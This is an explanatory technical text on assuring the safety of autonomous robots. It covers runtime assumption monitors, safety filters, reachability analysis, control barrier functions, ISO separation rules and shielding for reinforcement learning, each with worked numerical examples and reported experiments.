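Assumptions make verification faster, but the proof no longer applies if one of them is false. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) therefore also check the assumptions while the system operates. The designer describes which sequences of events can occur in the robot's surroundings. Software turns this description into a test environment for the model checker and into a monitor that raises an alarm if an event during operation does not fit the description.

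Their example is a cruise control for a car. The assumptions include that a driver never presses the brake and the accelerator together, and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions cut the proof from 32 minutes and 4,906 states to eight minutes and 1,677 states. The researchers then removed the code that stopped a driver from accelerating dangerously, so the program was correct only if drivers behaved well. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the violation.

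After an alarm, the system can record the event, hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that also identifies which assumption has failed, so that the robot can respond to that failure. But a robot in the middle of a rescue may not have time to hand over control, and stopping may allow the person it is rescuing to come to harm.

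A monitor of this kind also checks only whether the reports it receives are consistent with each other. If the sensors wrongly report that the road is clear, the reports can still be consistent, in which case the monitor raises no alarm. In the NAO example, the human's safety depends most on the assumptions that people walk in straight lines and stop when the robot comes close. The proof doesn't use these assumptions, because it covers every possible prediction, so a monitor for the proof's own assumptions would raise no alarm when a pedestrian walked around the robot. To detect that, the robot has to compare its predictions with what people actually do.

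### Extending the proof beyond the decision

Engineers can also prove something about each component and combine the results. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover with separate programs for choosing goals, planning routes and following them. One proof shows that the goal program sends the rover to its charger when its data indicate that a recharge is needed. Another shows that every planned route contains the chosen destination. Together with proofs about the program that follows the route, these support a claim about the whole rover. A similar argument for a consequence engine would also need a theorem that a person is safe whenever the simulator predicts it. Because people's behaviour isn't precisely defined the way a route-planning algorithm is, the theorem would have to assume limits on how they behave.

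More recent work extends what engineers verify and when. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that separating checks during development from checks during operation fragments safety arguments, which then cannot adapt when the system changes. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development. It also describes how Ghosh and Smith model-check a drone's obligations and prohibitions as its context changes. Their work addresses a weakness of the 2015 engine, which judged an outcome equally bad in all circumstances.

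*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with symbolic checks on a robot arm. This approach may suit situations that are hard to capture in written rules, but the symbolic checks depend on the learned estimate, much as the NAO's decision module depends on its simulator. The estimate therefore needs separate evidence that it is accurate.

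That evidence has to come partly from tests on hardware. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for it, including avoiding collisions and gripping with the right force, and combined proofs made in advance with monitors that ran in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors caught deliberately introduced faults and showed that some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. Farrell and colleagues still describe assuring autonomous systems as an unresolved problem, and list modelling an unpredictable physical environment among its main difficulties.

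## How do safety filters guarantee safety from a model?

A safety filter checks each command from a robot's ordinary controller before it reaches the motors. It passes the command on if the robot could still stay safe after carrying it out, and otherwise changes it. The proofs about the consequence engine covered only its choice among predicted outcomes, whereas a filter's proof covers the robot's physical movement. It shows that the robot never enters a forbidden state as long as the real world stays within limits that the designers wrote into the model.

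### A fallback that still works

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) showed in *The Safety Filter* that many methods from control theory and machine learning have the same three parts. A fallback policy, such as braking, keeps the robot safe. A monitor tests whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. An intervention rule replaces or adjusts any action that fails the test.

The guarantee works by induction. Suppose the fallback works from the robot's current state. The filter passes an action only if the fallback will also work from the next state, under every disturbance the model allows. If the action fails this test, the robot uses the fallback, which the filter has already checked. In both cases the robot reaches another state from which the fallback works, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. The guarantee holds for any controller that proposes the actions, including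 a neural network or a careless human driver.

The designers specify the forbidden states, such as a collision. The safe set contains only states from which the robot can avoid the forbidden ones forever. A drone flying at a wall too fast to turn away is outside the safe set even before it crashes. Hsu and colleagues note that it is easy to find some safe set, since a robot that never moves will not drive into anything. The difficulty is finding one large enough for the robot to do its job.

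This structure fixes a weakness that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge in their consequence engine, which can't detect when an action would leave the robot with only harmful choices. A rollout could end with the robot a centimetre from a wall at full speed and still count as safe, because the robot hadn't hit the wall yet. A filter would reject that action because the robot could no longer brake in time.

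An engine could use this test with little extra computation. If braking takes one second, it could simulate half a second of each action followed by a second of braking. Testing 30 actions this way would take 45 simulated seconds, or 15% of the simulated time available to the 2014 robot, leaving the rest for longer rollouts.

### Braking for a person

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.5 metres before the brakes act and another 0.25 metres while they slow it down, so it needs 0.75 metres and one second to stop. A person walking straight towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 metres in that second. With 0.2 metres added for sensing error, the robot must begin its stop while the person is at least 2.55 metres away.

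For a robot speed v, a person's speed w, a reaction time T, braking a and a sensing margin C, the required separation is

S = vT + v²/(2a) + w(T + v/a) + C.

A filter can apply this ten times a second. If the person is 3 metres away, another tenth of a second at full speed closes the gap by at most 26 centimetres, to 2.74 metres. This is more than 2.55 metres, so the robot may continue. At the next check, continuing could reduce the gap to 2.48 metres, so the filter stops the robot.

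The robot can also slow down as the person gets closer. At a separation of 1.5 metres, the formula allows a speed of 0.36 metres a second. At 1 metre the robot must already be standing still, because the person could walk 0.8 metres before the brakes acted. In the original example, halving the reaction time would reduce the required separation by 65 centimetres, while doubling the braking strength would reduce it by 53.

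The rule guarantees that the robot has stopped by the time it and the person meet. It doesn't prevent contact, since the person can still walk into a stationary robot. The guarantee also depends on the assumed walking speed. If the person ran at 3 metres a second from 2.55 metres away, the robot would still be moving at about 0.7 metres a second when they met.

### The separation rule in factories

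Factories already use a rule of this kind, called speed and separation monitoring. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the required distance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first three terms are the distance the person covers, the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and its stopping distance. C allows for how far a body part can reach past the sensor before being detected, and the last two terms allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main industrial standard, moved these formulas into a binding annex.

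The rule relies on assumptions about how the person moves, rather than predictions of what they intend. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot-safety project, assumes that the person walks directly towards the robot, at 1.6 metres a second if the equipment can't safely monitor their speed. The NAO humanoid's engine could infer the wrong goal from a glance, but this rule doesn't use the person's gaze. A sudden turn doesn't break its assumptions either, unless the person moves faster than the assumed speed.

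The assumed speed is still a prediction about people, though a modest one. The approach speeds in ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010), are based on walking and arm movements and exclude running, jumping and falling. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the standard's speed for a reaching hand as 2 metres a second. If the example used that speed, the robot would need 2.95 metres instead of 2.55.

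These figures may not suit robots in hospitals or care homes. The introduction to the current ISO 10218-2 limits the series to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults (ISO, 2025). Hartmann and colleagues add that the standard's first part excludes medical robots and service robots that interact with the public. The assumed speeds and intended setting therefore don't cover a child running down a corridor.

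Stopping distance is also harder to predict for walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing program and where it is in its stride. Engineers can measure the worst stop they observe, but that is weaker evidence than a certified limit. A legged robot may also fall if it freezes.

### Searching for a backup plan

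Braking is not always the best fallback. A robot may be too close to stop but still able to swerve. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, looks for a new backup plan in every control cycle. From the present state x₀, it searches for commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that

- make u₀ as close as possible to the command that the ordinary controller requested;
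- follow the model, so that each next state is x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i);
- keep every state and command within its limits;
- end in a terminal safe set, where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

If a plan exists that begins with the requested command, the robot carries out that command unchanged. If only other plans exist, it carries out the permitted command closest to the requested one. The filter searches again after each step.

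If the new search finds no plan, the robot continues with the last successful plan, which now has one fewer step to run. Even if every later search fails, that plan brings the robot into the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. The filter lets the robot start only after it has found a plan that ends safely. A filter with a poor backup method intervenes more often, because it rejects actions from which a better method could have recovered. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech thesis, studies how the quality of the backup affects the filter's caution.

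A plan made with a perfect model works exactly. To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a tube that should contain the real path with a chosen probability. They tighten the limits on the predicted path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. The tube widens with time, so short plans lose less room. In the earlier example with L = 1.1, the error could reach 57 centimetres after ten seconds but only about two centimetres after one second. A filter that only has to predict until the robot stops can therefore use a much less accurate model.

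Wabersich and Zeilinger illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum, which shows that it works but gives little evidence about robots near people. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that minor departures from the model can make the filter fail. A small push, for example, may move a robot to a state from which no permitted plan exists. They add a second optimisation that allows violations of the limits but penalises them. This optimisation always has a solution, and over time it steers the robot back to states where the original filter works.

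### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A predictive filter searches for one plan from the robot's present state. Before the robot starts, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes every state from which a safe response exists. It treats the problem as a game between the robot and an opponent that controls disturbances such as wind, slippery floors or people's movements.

The designers first define a margin g(x), which is negative in forbidden states and otherwise gives the distance to the nearest one. The computer then calculates a value V(x) for every state, working backwards in time until the values settle at

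V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here u is the robot's action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. The states where V is at least zero form the largest safe set under the model. The filter passes an action if V stays at or above zero after the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the action that gives the highest V after the worst disturbance.

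For a robot driving at a wall with no reaction time, V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, v²/(2a). At a speed of 1 metre per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, V reaches zero 25 centimetres from the wall. At 20 centimetres, the robot hasn't touched the wall, but V is −5 centimetres and no action can prevent the crash. If a wet floor might reduce the deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, V is calculated for that worst case and reaches zero at 33 centimetres.

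The method needs a value for each point on a grid that covers all the variables, so the memory and computation required grow exponentially with the number of variables. The table uses 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value.

| Variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Robot's position and heading | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | The same, with speed | 100 million | 0.8 gigabytes |
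| 6 | The same, with one person's position | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |
| 14 | Angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm | 10^28 | Out of reach |

Each additional person adds at least two variables and multiplies the number of grid points by 10,000. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a basic implementation must also try every combination of commands at every point. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables, while *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at five. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the guarantee is lost unless engineers verify the approximation separately.

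The work of calculating values on a grid grows only in proportion to the number of time steps, unlike that of simulating a full tree of actions. The robot also doesn't have to do this work while it moves. But if the furniture moves or a heavy load weakens the brakes, the stored values no longer fit the situation, and the computer has to recalculate them.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that switches to its fallback only at the edge of the safe set can make the robot jerk back and forth, because the ordinary controller keeps driving it back towards the edge. Control barrier functions avoid this by limiting how fast the robot may approach the edge. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents a widely used version developed with cars in mind.

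The designers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set. At every moment the command u must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the robot can reach the edge but not cross it. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one. For many robots the condition is linear in the command, and a standard quadratic program can find this command within milliseconds.

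In the earlier example of the robot driving at a wall, h is its distance from the wall and v is its speed, so dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ γh. If γ is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and at up to half that speed when it is half a metre away. It therefore slows down smoothly instead of braking at the last moment.

γ has to be small enough for the robot's brakes. If γ is 4, the robot may keep its speed of 1 metre a second until it is 25 centimetres from the wall. To satisfy the inequality after that, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared, but its brakes provide only 2, so the program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety conditions and motor limits, and derives tests that show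 in advance where a solution exists. With γ = 2, the brakes are strong enough, but the robot has to start slowing at 50 centimetres, twice the distance that the reachability calculation required, at least with this simple choice of h.

Finding a valid h is often harder than using it. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) find that, for small systems with known equations, reachability comes closest to the largest safe set, while barrier functions take almost no computation if the equations have a suitable form. Where the value function V is smooth, it can serve as h, which combines the large safe set with gentle corrections but still requires the computationally intensive grid.

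### A robot arm among moving people

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tested filters on a UR10e industrial arm. A camera tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a radar sensor checked the person's position. Parma and colleagues defined h as the smallest predicted distance between the arm and the person during an emergency stop, minus a 25-centimetre margin. The prediction used the person's measured acceleration, whereas the standard rule assumes a constant speed of approach.

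One version could swerve freely to avoid the person. The other mainly slowed down along its planned path and could stray from it only slightly. Parma and colleagues compared both with the ordinary separation rule in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, using the same recorded human movements each time.

| Simulated filter | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary separation rule | 41 | 100% |
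| Barrier function, free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, slowing along the path | 789 | 92.9% |

On the physical arm, the path-following version strayed from its planned path by an average of 1.1 centimetres, compared with 2.3 centimetres for the version that could swerve. The solver missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. In those cycles the arm repeated its previous command.

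The gain in laps is large, but it comes partly from replacing a cautious assumption with a prediction. In the hardware test, h became negative when the person moved quickly towards the arm, meaning that the arm was inside the margin the filter was supposed to protect. Sometimes the arm was still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse at once. It then braked and usually backed away. Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee holds only while the person's movement and the arm's motors stay within the framework's assumptions. They suggest a wider margin, which would reduce the productivity gain.

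The reported numbers measure productivity and accuracy, but not the rate of dangerous approaches on the physical arm. Recent work on humanoids provides even less evidence. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter on a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, with commands sent 50 times a second. The robot kept its balance after a light push while avoiding nearby boxes, but the demonstration included no safety statistics, and the learned filter has no formal guarantee. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) simplifies the problem on the same type of robot by correcting only the walking speed and direction and leaving the joints to the robot's walking controller.

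### The price of assuming the worst

A person who can walk in any direction at 1.6 metres a second could be anywhere within 1.6 metres of their present position after one second, and within 16 metres after ten. A consequence engine that used this assumption over its ten-second horizon would rarely find a safe action indoors. A safety filter can use the assumption because it has to protect the robot only until the robot reaches the safe set, typically at a standstill.

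Even so, the assumption causes the freezing robot problem in crowds. The robot in the braking example may not move at all when someone is within a metre. Trautman and colleagues tested their robot in a cafeteria with about one person per square metre. If people stood at random at that density, at least one would be within a metre of the robot about 96% of the time.

Designers can narrow the range of human behaviour a filter allows for, for instance by assuming that drivers obey traffic rules, or by adjusting the limits to what each person has done so far. Hsu and colleagues point out that such filters usually lose the guarantee of permanent safety unless further assumptions about people hold. Probabilistic filters permit a small chance of failure, so they may not protect against rare behaviour. This can be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but is much harder to accept for a car.

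The guarantee requires more than a bound on people's speed. *Physical AI* lists fresh measurements with justified limits on their error, corrections that the robot can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Engineers can test many of these requirements directly, by measuring stopping distances on the worst floor or delays under the heaviest computing load. This is an advantage over a model of intentions, which engineers can't measure in the same way.

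A filter can protect a robot from some objects missing from its map. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that treats all unseen space as occupied and rejects any action that would prevent it from stopping within known free space. It would stop before reaching an unexpected box. The proof assumes that nothing in the building moves and that the sensors never report occupied space as free, so the filter needs a separate allowance for a person stepping out from behind a door.

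### Restraint without rescue

Most filters prevent the robot from causing harm but don't make it help anyone. If a person walks towards a hole while the robot stands at a safe distance, the filter does not intervene. The backup plan therefore fixes only part of the consequence engine's weakness. In the grid world of Dennis and colleagues, a braking filter would have allowed the first move that cut the robot off from the second human, because the robot could still stop safely afterwards.

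In principle, designers could include "a person is in the hole" among the forbidden states. But a worst-case model would then represent the person as an opponent who tries to fall in and dodges the robot. The robot could guarantee a rescue only from the few positions where it could block every route to the hole. To attempt a rescue from anywhere else, it would need to predict what the person will probably do, which the worst-case method was meant to avoid.

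A filter can also prevent a rescue that a consequence engine has chosen. In the thought experiment with the hole, a filter that forbids collisions would block the low-speed collision, and a separation rule would stop the robot well before it reached the person's path. Designers who want to protect people from both falls and collisions have to decide when a predicted fall justifies relaxing the filter.

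## What does shielding add, and what model does it need?

A shield does much the same job as a safety filter, but engineers compute it from a written rule and a model that usually has a finite number of states. The rule can cover the order and timing of events as well as forbidden positions. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. Without protection, the software finds out that an action is dangerous by trying it.

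### From a rule to a set of safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

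The engineers write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. One part of the rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks what the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been closed. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change. Its limits must be wide enough to include everything the real tank can do, but it needs no probabilities. The two automata form a game with 602 states, in which the shield controls the valve and an opponent controls the flow of water.

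The software solves the game backwards. It starts with the states that break the rule and marks them as dangerous. It then adds every state from which the opponent can force the game into a dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region, where the shield can always keep the rule. The shield allows an action only if every result permitted by the abstraction lies in this region.

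For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that the rule doesn't state. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which six litres could flow in and none flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. A consequence engine with a two-second horizon would not detect this risk.

### Offering actions or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a finished controller that cannot take a list as input. If the controller ranks its possible actions, the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

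Replacing actions complicates learning, because the reward comes from an action the learner did not choose. Designers can penalise the rejected action or give it the replacement's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that in either case the final policy may contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

One test of shields used a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise around a block. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. Safety did not reduce the reward in this test, since each crash brought a penalty and a restart.

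### Shields that accept some risk

If a person might step in any direction, a shield that assumes the worst may leave a robot with no permitted action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. For each action, a model checker calculates the probability of harm within a set number of steps if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards.

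The shield compares each action with the safest one available. Suppose three actions avoid harm with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and the shield requires at least 0.9 times the highest of these. The cut-off is 0.891, so the shield allows the first two. A relative threshold always allows at least one action, even when every option is dangerous.

Jansen and colleagues' own formula applies the threshold δ to the probability of harm, v. It allows an action a if

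δ · v(a) ≤ v(safest action).

In the example, the probabilities of harm are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. With δ = 0.9, only the first action passes, because 0.9 × 0.05 is 0.045, which is more than 0.01. The second would pass only if δ were 0.2 or lower. If a perfectly safe action is available, Jansen and colleagues' formula blocks every action with any risk, whereas a threshold on the probability of safety could still allow a 10% risk of harm.

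The researchers tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They learned the ghosts' habits in small mazes and computed the shield by looking ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shielded learner won 84% of games and the unshielded one 4%, with average scores of 535 and −360. In a large maze with four ghosts, neither learner won a game because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player, but the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340. Computing the shield for the large maze took five and a half hours on one processor core.

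A limit on risk can also fail when the robot takes repeated risks. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 10% limit over four steps. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield always allows the risky action, because the agent could still choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a 34% chance of coming to harm. A shield that remembered earlier risks could prevent this, but Könighofer and colleagues say that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious.

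### Calculating only what lies ahead

A robot visits few of the states in a large model, so most of the computation is wasted if the risk in every state is calculated in advance. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the shield calculates risk while the agent is travelling to its next decision point, such as the end of a corridor. It considers only the states that the agent and others could reach by then and within a set number of further steps.

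They tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake collects apples and loses if it runs into its rival or itself. In 200 trial calculations, the shield always finished within a second when it looked up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps, the slowest calculation took about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded learner never lost a training game through a collision. It then won 96 of 100 games with its shield on, compared with 54 for a learner trained without one. In a further experiment with neural networks, Könighofer and colleagues turned the shield on and off after training. The table gives wins in 1,000 games, with the average reward in brackets.

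| Training | Played without shield | Played with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 870 (78) | 913 (96) |
| With shield | 698 (39) | 906 (93) |

The shielded snake never lost through a collision, only when its rival finished its apples first. But when the shield was turned off, the network trained with it did much worse than the one that had learned from its own crashes. If a robot's shield fails in use, a controller trained with it may therefore be more dangerous than one trained without it. Penalising each blocked action during training reduced this problem but did not remove it.

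In some training runs, a strict shield put the snake at a disadvantage by keeping it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the rival time to collect its own apples.

The calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where a delay is acceptable. A warehouse robot can often wait at an empty junction, but waiting may be dangerous if the robot is standing in someone's path.

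### Sampling futures from a learned model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned model instead of a hand-written one. Experts only label which states are unsafe, and a neural network called DreamerV3 learns from experience to predict what follows each action. The shield samples 512 futures, each 15 steps long, in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its usual policy. Other networks estimate the harm beyond that, up to step 30. The shield allows the action if at least 99% of the futures look safe. Otherwise, a learned backup policy chooses the action.

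The aim is a 90% chance of staying safe, and the other nine percentage points allow for error. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that an estimate from m samples is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

Here δ is the chance that the estimate is too far off. With ε = 0.09, 512 samples give a confidence of only about 75%.

The proof also assumes that the learned probabilities are wrong by at most ε/n at each of the n steps, which is 0.3 percentage points for 30 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli derive how much data would ensure this accuracy in a simple world whose states can be listed in a table. For a grid with four moves and four possible next squares, their formula requires over 11 million trials of each action in each square for 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, so fewer trials might be enough, but each of their experiments had only ten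 million steps in total.

They tested the shield on five Atari games, with one training run per game. The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield.

| Game | Violations, unshielded | Violations, shielded | Best score, unshielded | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
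| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% with almost no loss in best score. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the goals of avoiding harm and scoring points happened to align in these games. In Enduro, an older algorithm with no shield had fewer violations than the shielded one. The model and the backup policy are also learned from scratch, so the method offers few guarantees early in training.

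Alshiekh and colleagues had also used Seaquest, a game about a submarine that rescues divers. Their shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's internal state. The learner never broke the rules about when to surface, and its score did not change. These rules were easier to keep than Goodall and Belardinelli's, which also counted every hit by an enemy. Still, where engineers can describe the relevant part of the world exactly, a small hand-written model can give much stronger protection than a large learned one.

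### Compared with a consequence engine

| Method | Computed in advance | Guaranteed if the model is correct | Only estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | Nothing | The robot chooses correctly among the predicted outcomes | What people do, usually from one rollout per action |
| Worst-case shield | Every state in the model | The robot never breaks the rule | Nothing within the model |
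| Probabilistic shield | The risk of each action in each relevant state | The lowest risk the robot can achieve over the next few steps | Probabilities of what others do |
| Online shield | Only the model of others' behaviour | The same risk, if the calculation finishes in time | Probabilities of what others do |
| Approximate shield | A learned model and backup policy, which training keeps updating | A limit on the sampling error | The model, the risk and the effect of the backup |

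Approximate shielding is closest to a consequence engine because it also simulates futures from the present state. The exact methods cover every future that their model allows, including rare combinations of movements that a few rollouts would probably miss. They also account for the choices the robot will have later. In Dennis and colleagues' grid world, the robot's first move cut it off from the second human. A probabilistic shield that had a long enough horizon and counted a human's fall as harm would have included the danger to the second human in the risk of the first move.

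A shield with such a rule could also make the robot intervene, which most safety filters cannot do. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of falling if the robot carries on, and a 10% chance if it steps into their path. Under Jansen and colleagues' formula with δ = 0.9, the shield blocks carrying on because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, which is more than the 0.1 risk if the robot steps in. The shield would then depend on its model of the person, just as the consequence engine does.

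### When the abstraction leaves something out

Suppose the valve on the water tank lets in up to three litres a second instead of the two assumed in the shield's model. The shield would still allow the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds.

The shield can also stop protecting the tank before that happens. After one second the level may be 96 litres, which the abstraction rules out. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, such an observation moves the game to a "paradise state", where the shield counts as having won and allows every action, so the protection ends when the robot receives evidence that its model is wrong.

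Without this convention, impossible moves would count against the shield, so the opponent could always win by making one, and the software would find no safe actions. But a robot in operation doesn't have to follow it. In a 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for when the agent leaves the winning region. The same fallback could take over whenever an observation contradicts the abstraction, but it would not help with an object that the sensors never report.

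Wider limits in the abstraction can prevent some of these failures. If the engineers allow for three litres a second, the shield forbids opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93, which is a small restriction. Allowing for every movement a person could make is much more restrictive and can leave the robot unable to move.

Könighofer and colleagues show that an overly cautious shield can reduce performance, using a simulated delivery drone that the wind sometimes blows off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the drone learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or the strictest one, but it had more collisions than with the strictest one.

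Designers can also account for how little they have observed. If they have watched 50 people at a corner and none turned left, the probability of a left turn could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence, although simple counting would give zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that use a range for each probability and assume the worst value within it. As the data grow, the ranges narrow and the shield blocks fewer actions. In experiments, these shields kept learners safe in unknown environments, and rewards recovered as samples increased.

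This is the best approach for behaviour that the designers have thought of but seldom seen. It doesn't help with behaviour for which the model has no state, such as a person falling over. Like the margins from conformal prediction, the ranges hold only if people keep behaving as they did in the data. Somebody has to collect that data before the shield can be relied on.

Shields can also change during operation. Könighofer and colleagues' Snake shield recalculates the risks after each of the rival's decisions, if there is time. They also describe earlier work by Fulton and Platzer, who prepared several verified models and let the system select among them as data arrived. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues work on shields that adapt by learning the model.

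Adapting a shield does not always make it safer. Jansen and colleagues temporarily loosen their shield when the learner stops making progress, which helps a stuck robot by letting it take more risk. As with adaptive margins, the correction comes only after the first unexpected event. The proof that a learner will still converge on a good policy applies only if the shield's restrictions stay fixed.

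Model size remains a practical limit. According to Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 article, current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. As with the grids used for reachability, each extra person multiplies the number of states. Demonstrations are still mostly small. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses grid worlds, including one where an agent on slippery ground has to avoid lava. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% left only a few violations, while the unshielded learner kept falling in throughout training.

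Jansen and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the risk from each ghost separately and then combining the results. For a robot and two people on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, this replaces a trillion combinations of positions with two sets of 100 million. The method relies on collisions with the two people being independent, which is unlikely if they are walking together or making room for each other in a corridor.

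## Can learned world models replace the hand-built simulator?

A hand-built simulator contains only what its designers put into it. The e-puck's simulator had walls, a hole and other robots, and adding an open bag of sweets or a person reaching for a cup would take a lot of work. A learned world model gets its predictions from recordings instead. Engineers train a neural network on many sequences of camera images and the robot's actions until it predicts what follows each action.

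Some learned world models take the current camera picture and a planned movement and produce a short video of the predicted result, which a person can watch and judge. They also use computation on details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Other models convert each picture into a set of numbers, called a latent state, that keeps the predictable features of the scene and drops most of the detail. They predict only how these numbers change. This is usually faster, but nobody can check a prediction by looking at it, and the conversion can drop something important.

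### Planning with V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a latent-state model they built at Meta in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent state of hidden parts of each video from the rest. They then kept this network fixed and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given the latent state of one picture and the gripper's position and next movement, the second network predicts the latent state a quarter of a second later.
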